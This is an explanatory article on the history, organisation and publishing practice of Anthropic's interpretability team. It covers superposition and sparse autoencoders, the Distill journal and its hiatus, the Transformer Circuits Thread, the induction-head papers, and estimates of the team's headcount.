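# Anthropic's interpretability team: how it grew, how it is organised and how it publishes

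## Interpretability, Anthropic and the public record of the team

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has worked on it since 2021, and its interpretability team has grown from a handful of researchers into one of the largest groups of its kind. The team mainly publishes long interactive reports and short notes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread (the Thread), whereas most researchers in the field send their papers to peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

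### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the training data. Claude turns the words of a question into numbers, passes them through many layers and turns the result back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers in the middle of this process.

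The people who run a model can see every neuron, every connection and which neurons activate on a given answer, as Astral Codex Ten's lay introduction *The Story So Far* points out, but they don't know what these mean. Developers design only the training process, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost none of them understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer those mechanisms. The paper divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. By its standard, someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

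Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study. In image-recognition networks, many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or an edge, but most neurons in language models respond to a mix of different things. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of Anthropic's team, gave the usual explanation in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He said an image model needs only so many curve detectors, but a language model has to represent the colours, the cities and the streets in every city, which far outnumber its neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

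A layer with only two neurons can show how that could work. Its state is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. With one concept per neuron, the layer would hold two concepts. It could hold five (red, chicken, Paris, screwdriver and friendship) if each had its own direction on the sheet, spaced 72 degrees apart in that order, like the spokes of a wheel. When red is present at strength 1, the point is one unit along the red spoke. The next layer can then measure how far the point lies along each of the five spokes. Red scores 1, its neighbours chicken and friendship score 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far spokes score −0.81. If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from every score and sets anything below zero to zero, only red remains, at 0.69.

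The trick fails when concepts occur together. If red and Paris are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's score to 0.19 because they point in largely opposite directions. Chicken, which lies between them and is absent, scores 0.62, so it is the only concept left after the same subtraction. Overlap therefore helps only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two rarely occur together.

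Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found this trade-off in very small networks trained on artificial data. The networks had two dimensions in which to represent five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. The matter is still in dispute, and Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the jumbled neurons of a much-studied early image model.

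In the team's papers, a *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as each of the five directions in the example. The term is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, leaning towards one without insisting on it. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. In a small circuit that computes the absolute value of a number *x*, one neuron passes on *x* when *x* is positive, a second passes on −*x* when *x* is negative, and the next layer adds the two.

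If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. To do this, they train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. In the example, it would take in the two activations, expand them into five numbers and compress those back into two. Training penalises the SAE for any difference between its input and output, and for the total activity of the five numbers. The second penalty pushes most of the five to zero on any given input, and ideally each comes to track a single concept. The method is also called dictionary learning. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They examine afterwards what activates each feature, and label it. They also have to choose how many features to allow, and nobody knows the right number for a real model, unlike the toy one.

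### Anthropic and its research teams

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. Chris Olah, the corresponding author of *Toy Models*, is one of the eight founders. The company is based in San Francisco and had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for a listing on Nasdaq.

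Interpretability is one of seven groups on the company's research pages. In late November 2026 Anthropic gave the number of posts by each:

| Group | Posts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | Risks of AI models, and ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless |
| Frontier Red Team | 38 | Stress tests of what current systems can do |
| Interpretability | 35 | How language models work internally |
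| Engineering | 30 | The infrastructure behind Claude |
| Societal Impacts | 30 | Effects of AI on people, individually and collectively |
| Economics | 28 | Effects of AI on workers, firms and economies |
| Science | 20 | Use of AI to speed up scientific research |

These figures are a poor measure of the groups' size, and even of their output. They count posts on the company's main website, but the interpretability team publishes most of its work elsewhere, including in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, whose index already held 47 entries by November 2025. The list of groups also changes. As recently as July 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page described five teams, which did not include Engineering or Science. Three of those five (the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research) also belong to the Anthropic Institute, a body under the co-founder Jack Clark that Anthropic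 set up to tell the public what it learns about the challenges of powerful AI. Interpretability is not part of the Institute.

The team's stated mission is to study how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". For most of its history, the team pursued the long-term goal of understanding the models' mechanisms in full. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports a substantial shift over the past year towards work that can help with safety sooner.

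### How machine-learning research is normally published

Machine-learning researchers usually make a paper public before it has been peer reviewed. They post the complete manuscript, called a preprint, on a public server, nearly always arXiv. Moderators there check that the paper is on topic and looks like scholarship, but not whether its results are right. The authors also submit the paper to a conference. The big annual conferences carry most of the prestige in machine learning, whereas journals matter more in most sciences. The organisers send each submission to several researchers in the same field, who usually aren't told the authors' names. These reviewers write reports, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The process takes months, and the paper must fit a set format, typically eight to ten pages of main text with static figures.

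Peer review is easy to overrate, since reviewers seldom rerun the experiments. Acceptance means that a few independent experts read the paper and could have rejected it but didn't. Journals are another route to peer review and often allow longer papers. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a long review of the field by Sharkey and colleagues, went up as a preprint in January 2025 and appeared later that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that accepts submissions all year round.

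The team decides what appears on the Thread, when, and at what length. The site opened in December 2021 with a long paper on the mathematics of transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), a set of exercises, some rough video talks and two descriptions of software. It has since published large reports and small notes, including, from May 2023, informal collections called *Circuits Updates*. The index links to an earlier series on circuits in the web journal Distill, on which the site is modelled. Some papers, including *Toy Models*, are also available as preprints, but the suggested citation for *Toy Models* lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. The Thread is not a journal in the usual sense, since no outside editor or reviewer can reject a paper. Readers who want an independent check have to look elsewhere, for instance to the invited comments from outside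 researchers that *Toy Models* includes below its text.

### What outsiders can know about the team

The team's page on the company website lists its posts but not its members. Readers have to use other sources to work out how many people are on the team, who they are and what they do.

The team rarely states its size, but Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) put it at 17 people in April 2024, in a note for potential applicants in *Circuits Updates*. Such figures are the best available for their date, since no outsider is better placed to count, but a single total doesn't show who was counted as a member. The same set of notes announced a working group on network designs that would be easier to interpret. The group was part of both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team that does the first and largest stage of a model's training, so its members could reasonably count towards either.

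Anthropic is less reliable on questions of credit, because it is describing its own achievements. *Unlocking AI understanding*, its information sheet for the public, states that the team "pioneered" using dictionary learning to study AI models. Yet one of the comments below *Toy Models* comes from three researchers at another company, Conjecture, who had already tried sparse autoencoders. They succeeded on artificial data but got no clear result on a small language model. This was before the team's first large paper on the method, in October 2023. Anthropic's claim may be fair if it refers to getting the method to work on language models.

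Author lists are much more plentiful and give names, but they record who worked on a paper, not who belongs to a team. *Toy Models* has 16 authors, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Martin Wattenberg, who was at Harvard. Wattenberg is also one of the five people whom the paper marks as core research contributors, so even that label does not identify staff. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a project that Kola Ayonrinde had led as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a scheme for researchers from outside the company. Author lists also omit team members who spent the year on something else. *Toy Models* thanks more than fifty Anthropic colleagues who are not authors, without giving their teams. One of them, Tom Conerly, was signing notes on sparse autoencoders by April 2024, but the 2022 list does not show whether Conerly worked on interpretability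 at the time.

Affiliations also need care, because a paper may list an employer that the author joined after doing the work. Jeff Wu appears under *Toy Models* as a member of OpenAI's alignment team who had reproduced some of the results. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists Wu's affiliation as Anthropic, with a footnote explaining that Wu did the work before moving there.

The contribution statements at the end of many of the team's papers are better evidence of how the work gets done. According to the one in *Toy Models*, Olah suggested the basic model, Nelson Elhage ran the experiments, and Amodei took part in the discussions of strategy. Authors write these statements about themselves, by agreement, and leave out dead ends and disagreements.

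Job advertisements list the skills and title the company wanted when it posted them, and often the pay, but not how many people it hired, if any. Anthropic recruits for the team mainly under two titles, research scientist and research engineer. These titles may suggest a sharper division of labour than exists. Ameisen told Latent Space that research and engineering are not separate skill sets, because the most productive people can test their own ideas quickly, and much of that work is engineering.

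Interviews include details that the written record leaves out, such as people's careers. Ameisen, for example, fine-tuned Anthropic's commercial models before switching to interpretability. But people speak loosely in interviews, and hosts make mistakes. The host of that interview introduced Ameisen as lead author of "a fair number" of the team's recent papers, and Ameisen corrected this to one. In the April 2026 podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, Brink Lindsey (2026) introduced his son as leader of Anthropic's "psych team", but none of the seven groups on the company's research pages has that name. It could be a formal unit within Interpretability or just an informal name used in the office.

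## Distill, the journal that set the format (2017 to 2021)

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed journal for machine-learning articles, many with interactive figures. Volunteers edited it alongside their research jobs. It formally launched in March 2017 and stopped taking submissions in July 2021, five months before Anthropic's interpretability team opened the Thread. Chris Olah helped start and close the journal. Like later articles on the Thread, Distill's were long web pages with invited comments and statements of who did what.

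### Olah's career and the essay on research debt

Olah has no university degree. He said in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, that he left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. He then won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work for two years on whatever he liked. He spent about a year on 3D printers before switching to machine learning, which he learned partly from Michael Nielsen, who was running seminars in Toronto to prepare for writing a textbook on neural networks. A talk at Google led to a two-year internship. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left with colleagues to start Anthropic.

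Olah told the interviewer that many of his early contributions were illustrations of complicated ideas. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. Such work earned little formal credit. Olah and Carter (2017) argued in *Research Debt* that it deserved to count as research.

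Newcomers to many fields spend years learning what others have already found. Olah and Shan Carter blamed much of this on poor explanations, awkward notation and ideas that nobody had fully worked out, though people tend to accept it as necessary for progress. They called these problems research debt, after technical debt, the programmers' term for the trouble that hasty code causes later.

A poor explanation wastes more time when more people have to understand it. Suppose that each member of a group spends 10 hours writing up an idea and 2 hours understanding each of the other members' ideas. In a group of 101, that comes to 210 hours per person. If everyone spent 20 hours on writing and thereby halved the time it took to understand each idea, the total would fall to 120. In a group of five, the same extra care would raise the total from 18 hours to 24. Olah and Carter wrote that, in general,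 each person's effort grows as *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* the effort of understanding and *N* the number of people. They argued that when the burden gets too heavy, researchers specialise and the field fragments.

Olah and Carter's remedy was "distillation", which often meant changing an idea in order to explain it well. They argued that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so researchers can't hand the job to non-experts. They considered the possibility that few researchers did it because they wanted their work to look difficult. But they thought it mattered more that distillation offered no career path and didn't count as a real contribution, so it wasn't worth taking time away from new results. They based this explanation on their own experience, without data, and acknowledged that they might not be cynical enough, but they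 still founded a journal based on it.

In *Distill*, the launch announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that no machine-learning venue was dedicated to such work and that traditional venues couldn't publish interactive figures. They wrote that a proper journal would let authors claim academic credit for it. Carter, then a software engineer at Google Brain, and Olah set up Distill as an independent organisation, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In another announcement titled *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s" and hoped for articles that would let people work directly with machine-learning models.

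### What an article offered and what it cost

Readers of a Distill article could often change the example shown in a figure, which they can't do in a PDF. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, has a diagram of a network with a separate memory. Readers can move the pointer over it to see how the network shifts its attention among the stored values. In another figure, they can feed examples to a handwriting model and watch its activations change.

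Some articles also linked their diagrams to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun and change the code. Distill's editors (2018) reported in *Distill Update 2018* that over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed these articles. Readers could open a notebook without checking a result. Authors may have gained as much from the format as readers did. Gabriel Goh, for example, found gaps in their own understanding of momentum, a standard technique for training networks, while building a diagram for an article on it.

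Reviews took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. An editor first decided, usually within one to four weeks, whether a submission suited the journal. Outside reviewers then assessed it over one to three months. According to Distill's guide for authors, they looked for a significant contribution to the field's discussion, scientific integrity and outstanding communication, so the journal could reject a sound paper for not being clear enough. Once an article appeared, its reviews became public and readers could keep raising problems. If the author ignored a serious problem, the journal could display it in the article's margin. Editors took no part in reviewing their own papers and appointed an outside researcher as acting editor.

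According to the guide for authors, a suitable article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Few researchers had the design skills, so the editors coached them. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, according to the 2018 account, and the editors removed it from their official policy that year. By then the journal had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations, which is high for any journal, though the editors pointed out that a small journal can more easily publish only strong papers.

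In 2019, Distill tried a different kind of review on a paper that had already appeared elsewhere. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. They proposed that the alterations exploit patterns that people can't see but that help predict what an image shows. Olah and Ludwig Schubert invited comments from researchers already working on the question and from other experts. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and the original authors' replies.

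Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt a central experiment and got the same result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that the proposed explanation doesn't cover. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the comments had helped them refine their understanding. Few papers get such close scrutiny before acceptance, but this one was already famous and people wanted to test it.

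### The Circuits thread

A "thread" in Distill was a series of short, linked articles on a narrow topic, presenting research at an earlier stage than a full paper would. The Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and most of its authors worked at OpenAI. It had a lighter admission process than the rest of the journal. Authors already in the thread decided whether to admit a new article, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The thread was also meant to include critical commentary by invited experts, but all nine published entries are articles.

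*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the thread with three claims, presented as speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. Most of the paper's examples came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. One layer had a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The paper called this superposition.

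Researchers disagreed about whether single neurons track anything meaningful, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked for a case that sceptics could examine closely. *Curve Detectors* is entirely about ten neurons that seemed to detect curves at different angles, and it concentrates on one of them, 3b:379. When they generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves every time. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started.

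Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379. Images that activated it strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations were rare, and many images that activated the neuron weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's activity. The authors attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Readers could partly check this by switching one figure between the photographs and pictures of what in each photograph had affected the neuron. These showed faint curves in many of the doubtful images.

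In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then built a network by hand on the same principles. Its neurons responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. This is stronger evidence for their account than a collection of matching photographs, because a wrong account would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

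The researchers had expected to spend a week on the curve neurons, but spent months. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well. Anyone could join the project's chat channel, but only about 20 of its more than 300 members took an active part. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, recorded after the move to Anthropic, he said that the largest circuit the researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (mostly weights). The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters.

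### Why the editors stopped

*Distill Hiatus* (Distill's editors, 2021), published on July 2, announced a one-year pause that became indefinite. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted it. The editors no longer believed in the reasoning behind the journal. They wrote that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones were not swayed by the journal's status. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required, whereas *Research Debt* had mostly blamed lack of recognition. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, argued that explanation was still not keeping pace with new research.

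Several volunteers had burned out. The editors traced this partly to standards they couldn't meet and partly to conflicting duties, since they coached authors whose work they might then have to reject. Some editors did enough work on an article to deserve co-authorship, but accepting it would have made them judges of their own paper. A journal can survive on volunteer labour. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* also runs almost entirely on it and was publishing more than 250 papers a year after two decades, but Distill's editors had taken on much more work per article.

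Critics also accused the journal of promoting its editors. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists 13 entries, six with Olah as an author, and its *Distill 2017* lists five, three with Olah or Carter as an author. The editors replied that few people wrote this kind of article, so some overlap between editors and authors was unavoidable. The counts fit that explanation, but they also show why outsiders were suspicious. The editors had held back several of their own articles that they thought worth publishing, to avoid the appearance of favouritism.

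They now recommended self-publication for most papers, which was faster and let authors choose the format. They accepted that peer review can catch errors, filter out weak papers and give junior researchers feedback, but doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits. They wrote that authors who asked colleagues for comments often got more useful feedback, and got it sooner. They gave no figures for this, and their best evidence was the 2019 discussion, in which reviewers had worked far harder than usual because they thought the paper mattered.

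### From the hiatus to the Thread

The team explained its choice in a note that was still on the Thread's index page in June 2025. The researchers wrote that interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles, which they would previously have submitted to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they were following the example of David Ha, a researcher who had given papers such as *World Models* their own websites.

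The note explains why the team didn't publish in Distill, but not why it passed over other journals and conferences. Interactive figures are only a partial explanation, because Distill's editors had suggested VISxAI as a venue for visual explanations, and the team could have submitted static versions of its papers elsewhere. Distill had objected to such "proxy papers" on its home page because they multiply the work and divide attention. The team may have agreed, but this is an inference, since the note doesn't discuss peer review.

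Olah was already at Anthropic when he helped draft the announcement of Distill's hiatus, so one of the team's leading researchers had publicly argued for self-publication before the team's first paper came out. This suggests that the team self-published at least partly by preference, even though the note presents the website as a substitute for Distill.

The editors' other reasons apply less well to the Thread. Burnout explains why volunteers stopped editing other people's articles, but Anthropic could pay its own staff to spend 100 hours on one. The editors' argument about neutrality even counts against the Thread. They had recommended standalone websites because a paper on one organisation's blog could seem to belong mainly to that organisation, which might put off outside collaborators. In its original note, the team said it might host collaborations with other institutions. By December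 2025 that note was gone, and Anthropic had headed the page "Anthropic's Interpretability Research".

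## The first transformer papers and the team that wrote them (2021 and 2022)

The Thread opened on December 22, 2021, with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how some very small transformers make their predictions. The paper has 25 authors, but four of them did most of the research. The same four led the next paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, published on March 8, 2022. In it, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that a mechanism from those small models also matters in much larger ones. In both papers, the team tried to do for language models what Distill's Circuits thread had done for an image-recognition network.

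### Anthropic in 2021

When Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2021, Anthropic had 17 people and no office. He didn't say how many of them worked on interpretability.

Olah considered three vacancies the most urgent, two for engineers and one for a security expert. One engineer would keep the company's computing cluster running, which researchers were doing themselves at the time. The other would work out how to spread very large models across the cluster's machines. The cluster cost tens of millions of dollars a year, so Olah reckoned an engineer who made it 10% more reliable or efficient would be worth millions. He thought people often wrongly saw engineering as secondary to research, and gave the counterexample of Tom Brown, who was primarily an engineer and had been lead author on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

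Anthropic also wanted a data visualisation specialist for interpretability. Olah compared good visual tools to the glassware that made early chemistry experiments possible, and he wanted this person to take part in the research. The jobs page listed machine-learning researchers and engineers separately, but he said the company was looking for "ML generalists" who would do whichever kind of work helped most. Staff often programmed in pairs and set their research agenda as a group. Olah was recruiting and had reason to make Anthropic sound attractive, but the contribution statements in the two papers fit his description fairly well.

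### Who did what

The author lists mark two kinds of core contributor, one for research and one for infrastructure (the software and machines the research depended on).

| | *A Mathematical Framework* | *In-context Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 25 | 26 |
| Core research | Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson | Olsson, Elhage, Nanda |
| Core infrastructure | Elhage, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph, Ben Mann | Joseph, Nova DasSarma, Henighan, Mann |
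| Corresponding author | Chris Olah | Olah |
| Authors without a mark | 18 | 18 |

The 2022 paper has the same authors as the 2021 paper, plus Scott Johnston. All of them gave Anthropic as their affiliation, without naming a team. The best estimate is that four were on the interpretability team: Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and Olah. According to the contribution statement in *A Mathematical Framework*, its ideas came from about a year of conversations among those four. On that count, 21 of the people credited on the 2021 paper and 22 of those on the 2022 paper worked elsewhere in the company. The line between the team and the rest of the company wasn't sharp, since Elhage also helped build the systems Anthropic used to train its models.

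Olah led the 2021 project, developed its basic ideas, discovered the induction heads at the centre of both papers and drafted the text. Elhage trained the small models and built the main research tool. Olsson examined dozens of neurons and attention heads and described what each one did. Nanda improved the group's account of how attention heads work together, analysed the small models with Olah and made the draft easier to learn from. The authors warned that they couldn't fully separate their contributions. Olsson did most of the work on the 2022 paper, with Olah as a mentor. Elhage ran the experiments on models with an altered design, and Nanda helped write the tests that pick out induction heads.

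Most of the other authors had helped less directly. The majority of Anthropic's technical staff had worked on the systems for training large models, without which the team would have had little to study. Henighan and DasSarma ran the research cluster. Some senior people were more closely involved. Dario Amodei, for instance, suggested arranging the 2022 paper as a series of separate arguments and collected data for some of its models. But the 2021 paper has more names on it than the company had employees when Olah gave the interview, so the names are closer to a list of staff than to a record of who did the research.

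### What the papers found

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then process each token's numbers separately. GPT-3 had 96 of these layers. Elhage and colleagues studied models with no neurons and at most two layers of attention heads.

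Because each head only adds to the list, the researchers could multiply out the weights and separately study each route from an input token to a prediction. A model with no attention layers can use only the present token, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". In a one-layer model, each head can also use an earlier token. How strongly the head attends to that token depends on both tokens, but what it then predicts depends only on the earlier one. As a result, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

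With two layers, heads can work together. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", each word is one token, and the model has just read "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer has already marked "Dursley" as following "Mrs". A head in the second layer uses that mark to find "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The team called the second head an induction head. Induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model could not have memorised as phrases.

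Small models were enough because the aim was to find methods and simple mechanisms, and the researchers could calculate much of what they needed directly from the weights. But the expanded table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The models' lack of neurons is a bigger limitation, since neurons account for about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on neurons a major weakness. They suspected that superposition was the cause, and studied it in *Toy Models* nine months later.

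The 2022 paper is about in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's error at the 50th token with its error at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, didn't show the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could take the preceding token into account, one-layer models improved too. Disabling the induction heads in small models without neurons removed almost all of the in-context learning.

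That is strong evidence for small models, but Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. For the large models, they had no results from disabling heads, and only about 15 snapshots of each model from the whole of training. Some other change at the same point in training might have produced both the heads and the improvement. They described this part of their case as preliminary and indirect. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the team had found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This shows that induction heads are common, but not how much in-context learning they account for in the larger models.

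The 2022 study covered 34 models and more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers disabled a head. It still put little demand on the cluster compared with training a large model, because each test was a small job for a single processor and could often run when part of the cluster was idle. The team needed little engineering of its own partly because the rest of Anthropic had already built the cluster and trained the large models.

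### What the team released at the launch

The team's most important tool was Garcon, which Elhage created with help from Brown, Olah and Sam McCandlish. Researchers usually study a small model in a notebook on one computer, but the largest models don't fit on one. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool lets researchers study these models from an ordinary notebook. A researcher starts the model on the cluster, connects to it from the notebook and attaches short pieces of code, called probes, to named points inside it. A probe can record the activations at its point or change them, for example by setting a neuron to zero to see the effect. The software keeps track of which machine holds which part of the model.

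Probes ran on the cluster, so they could also search a large amount of text without sending all the results back. To learn what a neuron responded to, researchers could run millions of examples through the model and keep only the ten that activated it most. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. By the launch, the team used it for nearly all of its interpretability work, including on models small enough not to need it. Commonly used models could stay loaded, so a researcher with a new question got a first graph much sooner. Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website on top of Garcon, where colleagues could edit a text and watch a model's activations change. The team considered the site very important to its thinking but didn't present it in the 2021 paper.

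Anthropic's *PySvelte*, which Olah created, lets researchers make interactive web diagrams from Python, the main programming language of machine learning. The company released the code with a warning that it was "totally unsupported" and closed it to further changes on December 23, one day after the launch. Even so, Alan Cooney based the CircuitsVis library on it, and the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the interpretability tool TransformerLens, uses CircuitsVis to draw attention patterns. Anthropic's team has kept making such tools. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive display for studying attention heads. Its corresponding author is Tom Conerly, one of the 18 people listed without a mark on the 2021 paper.

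The exercises and videos were for people who wanted to learn the method. In the exercises, readers write the weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out a given algorithm. Anthropic's researchers had done this themselves to make sure they understood transformers down to individual parameters. The videos cover much of the same ground as the 2021 paper.

The team had built its tools mainly for itself. It didn't release Garcon's code, which was too closely tied to Anthropic's systems to be much use elsewhere, but it offered to talk to other labs that wanted something similar. It mostly gave outsiders explanations, which were more useful than the tools to anyone without a computing cluster. By the time the 2022 paper came out, researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had found induction heads in small models, and a master's student had found likely ones in publicly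 available models. A small team could reasonably expect more from publishing explanations than from maintaining software for other people.

Of the two papers, only *In-context Learning* also went up on arXiv, in September 2022, six months after it appeared on the Thread. The arXiv copy opens with a recommendation to read the web version instead. *A Mathematical Framework* stayed on the Thread, where the team could add to it. After publication, the researchers learned that a bug in one of their own libraries had made a diagram inaccurate, and that the heads in their two-layer model worked together in more ways than the diagram showed. Olah added a correction with a new diagram below the article, and the team put a notice next to the original.

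By the time of the AXRP interview, Nanda had left Anthropic and was about to join Google DeepMind, where he later led a team, as he told 80,000 Hours. He had also begun producing resources to help others enter the field. But he worried that the research could help people build more powerful models, which he considered the most likely way for his own work to do harm. He told AXRP about a proposed alternative to the transformer whose developers had compared it with induction heads. He didn't know whether the design was any good, but he thought the team's paper might have inspired it.

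## Hiring, headcount and leadership since 2023

Anthropic's interpretability team grew from about four members in 2021 to 17 in April 2024, with ten people hired in 2023. The 2024 figure comes from a note on the Thread in which Olah and colleagues described the team's hiring plans for people considering a career in the field. They estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, so the team had about a third of them.

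At most seven of the 17 could have been on the team before 2023, unless some of those ten had already left. Thirteen people signed notes in the Thread collection that contained the hiring plans, and only three of them (Olah, Tom Henighan and Tom Conerly) had co-written the team's first paper, which had 25 authors. Of the four people who had done most of the research for that paper, only Olah signed a note.

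### How the team grew

Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* describes a plan to hire a few people within two or three months and then probably slow down "while the team settles". It first went up in early July, apparently in 2023, since the latest dated work it mentions is from May of that year. The same text was still online in April 2024 but may have been out of date, because Olah and colleagues then expected to expand the team substantially that year and into 2025.

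By mid-2024 the team had 18 members, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. It had grown by only one since April, though several people could have joined and left in that time.

Success with sparse autoencoders helps explain the faster pace. The team started on them without knowing whether they would work, and invested more as the experiments went well. It then needed engineers to apply the method to much larger models. Anthropic also had a more general reason for building a big group. It said in its job advertisements that it believed the most important AI research would be "big science", with many people working together on a few large projects.

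The mid-2024 figure is the latest reliable count. A figure of about 50 members for December 2025 also circulates, but it has no published source. It matches the 2024 estimate for the whole field, so someone may have confused the two.

The team kept recruiting. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a page online in January 2026, the company told applicants that it had no vacancies for managers but that the team was "actively growing" its staff of scientists and engineers. Another website still listed Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026) on July 21. But job advertisements and new names on the Thread don't show how much the team grew. For example, Brian Chen signed a note in the April 2025 *Circuits Updates* but none in the collection from a year earlier, and this doesn't prove that Chen was a recent hire.

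The company's growth is not a reliable guide to the team's size either. In the April 2026 podcast, Lindsey guessed that Anthropic was maybe ten times bigger than when he had joined about two years before. The interpretability team would have had about 170 members if it had grown at the same rate, but a company can hire thousands of people to build and sell its products without expanding every research group to match.

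### Is it one of the largest groups?

There is good evidence that the team was the largest in the field in 2024. If the field had 50 positions and the team had 17, all other employers together had 33, and a second group would have needed more than half of those to match the team.

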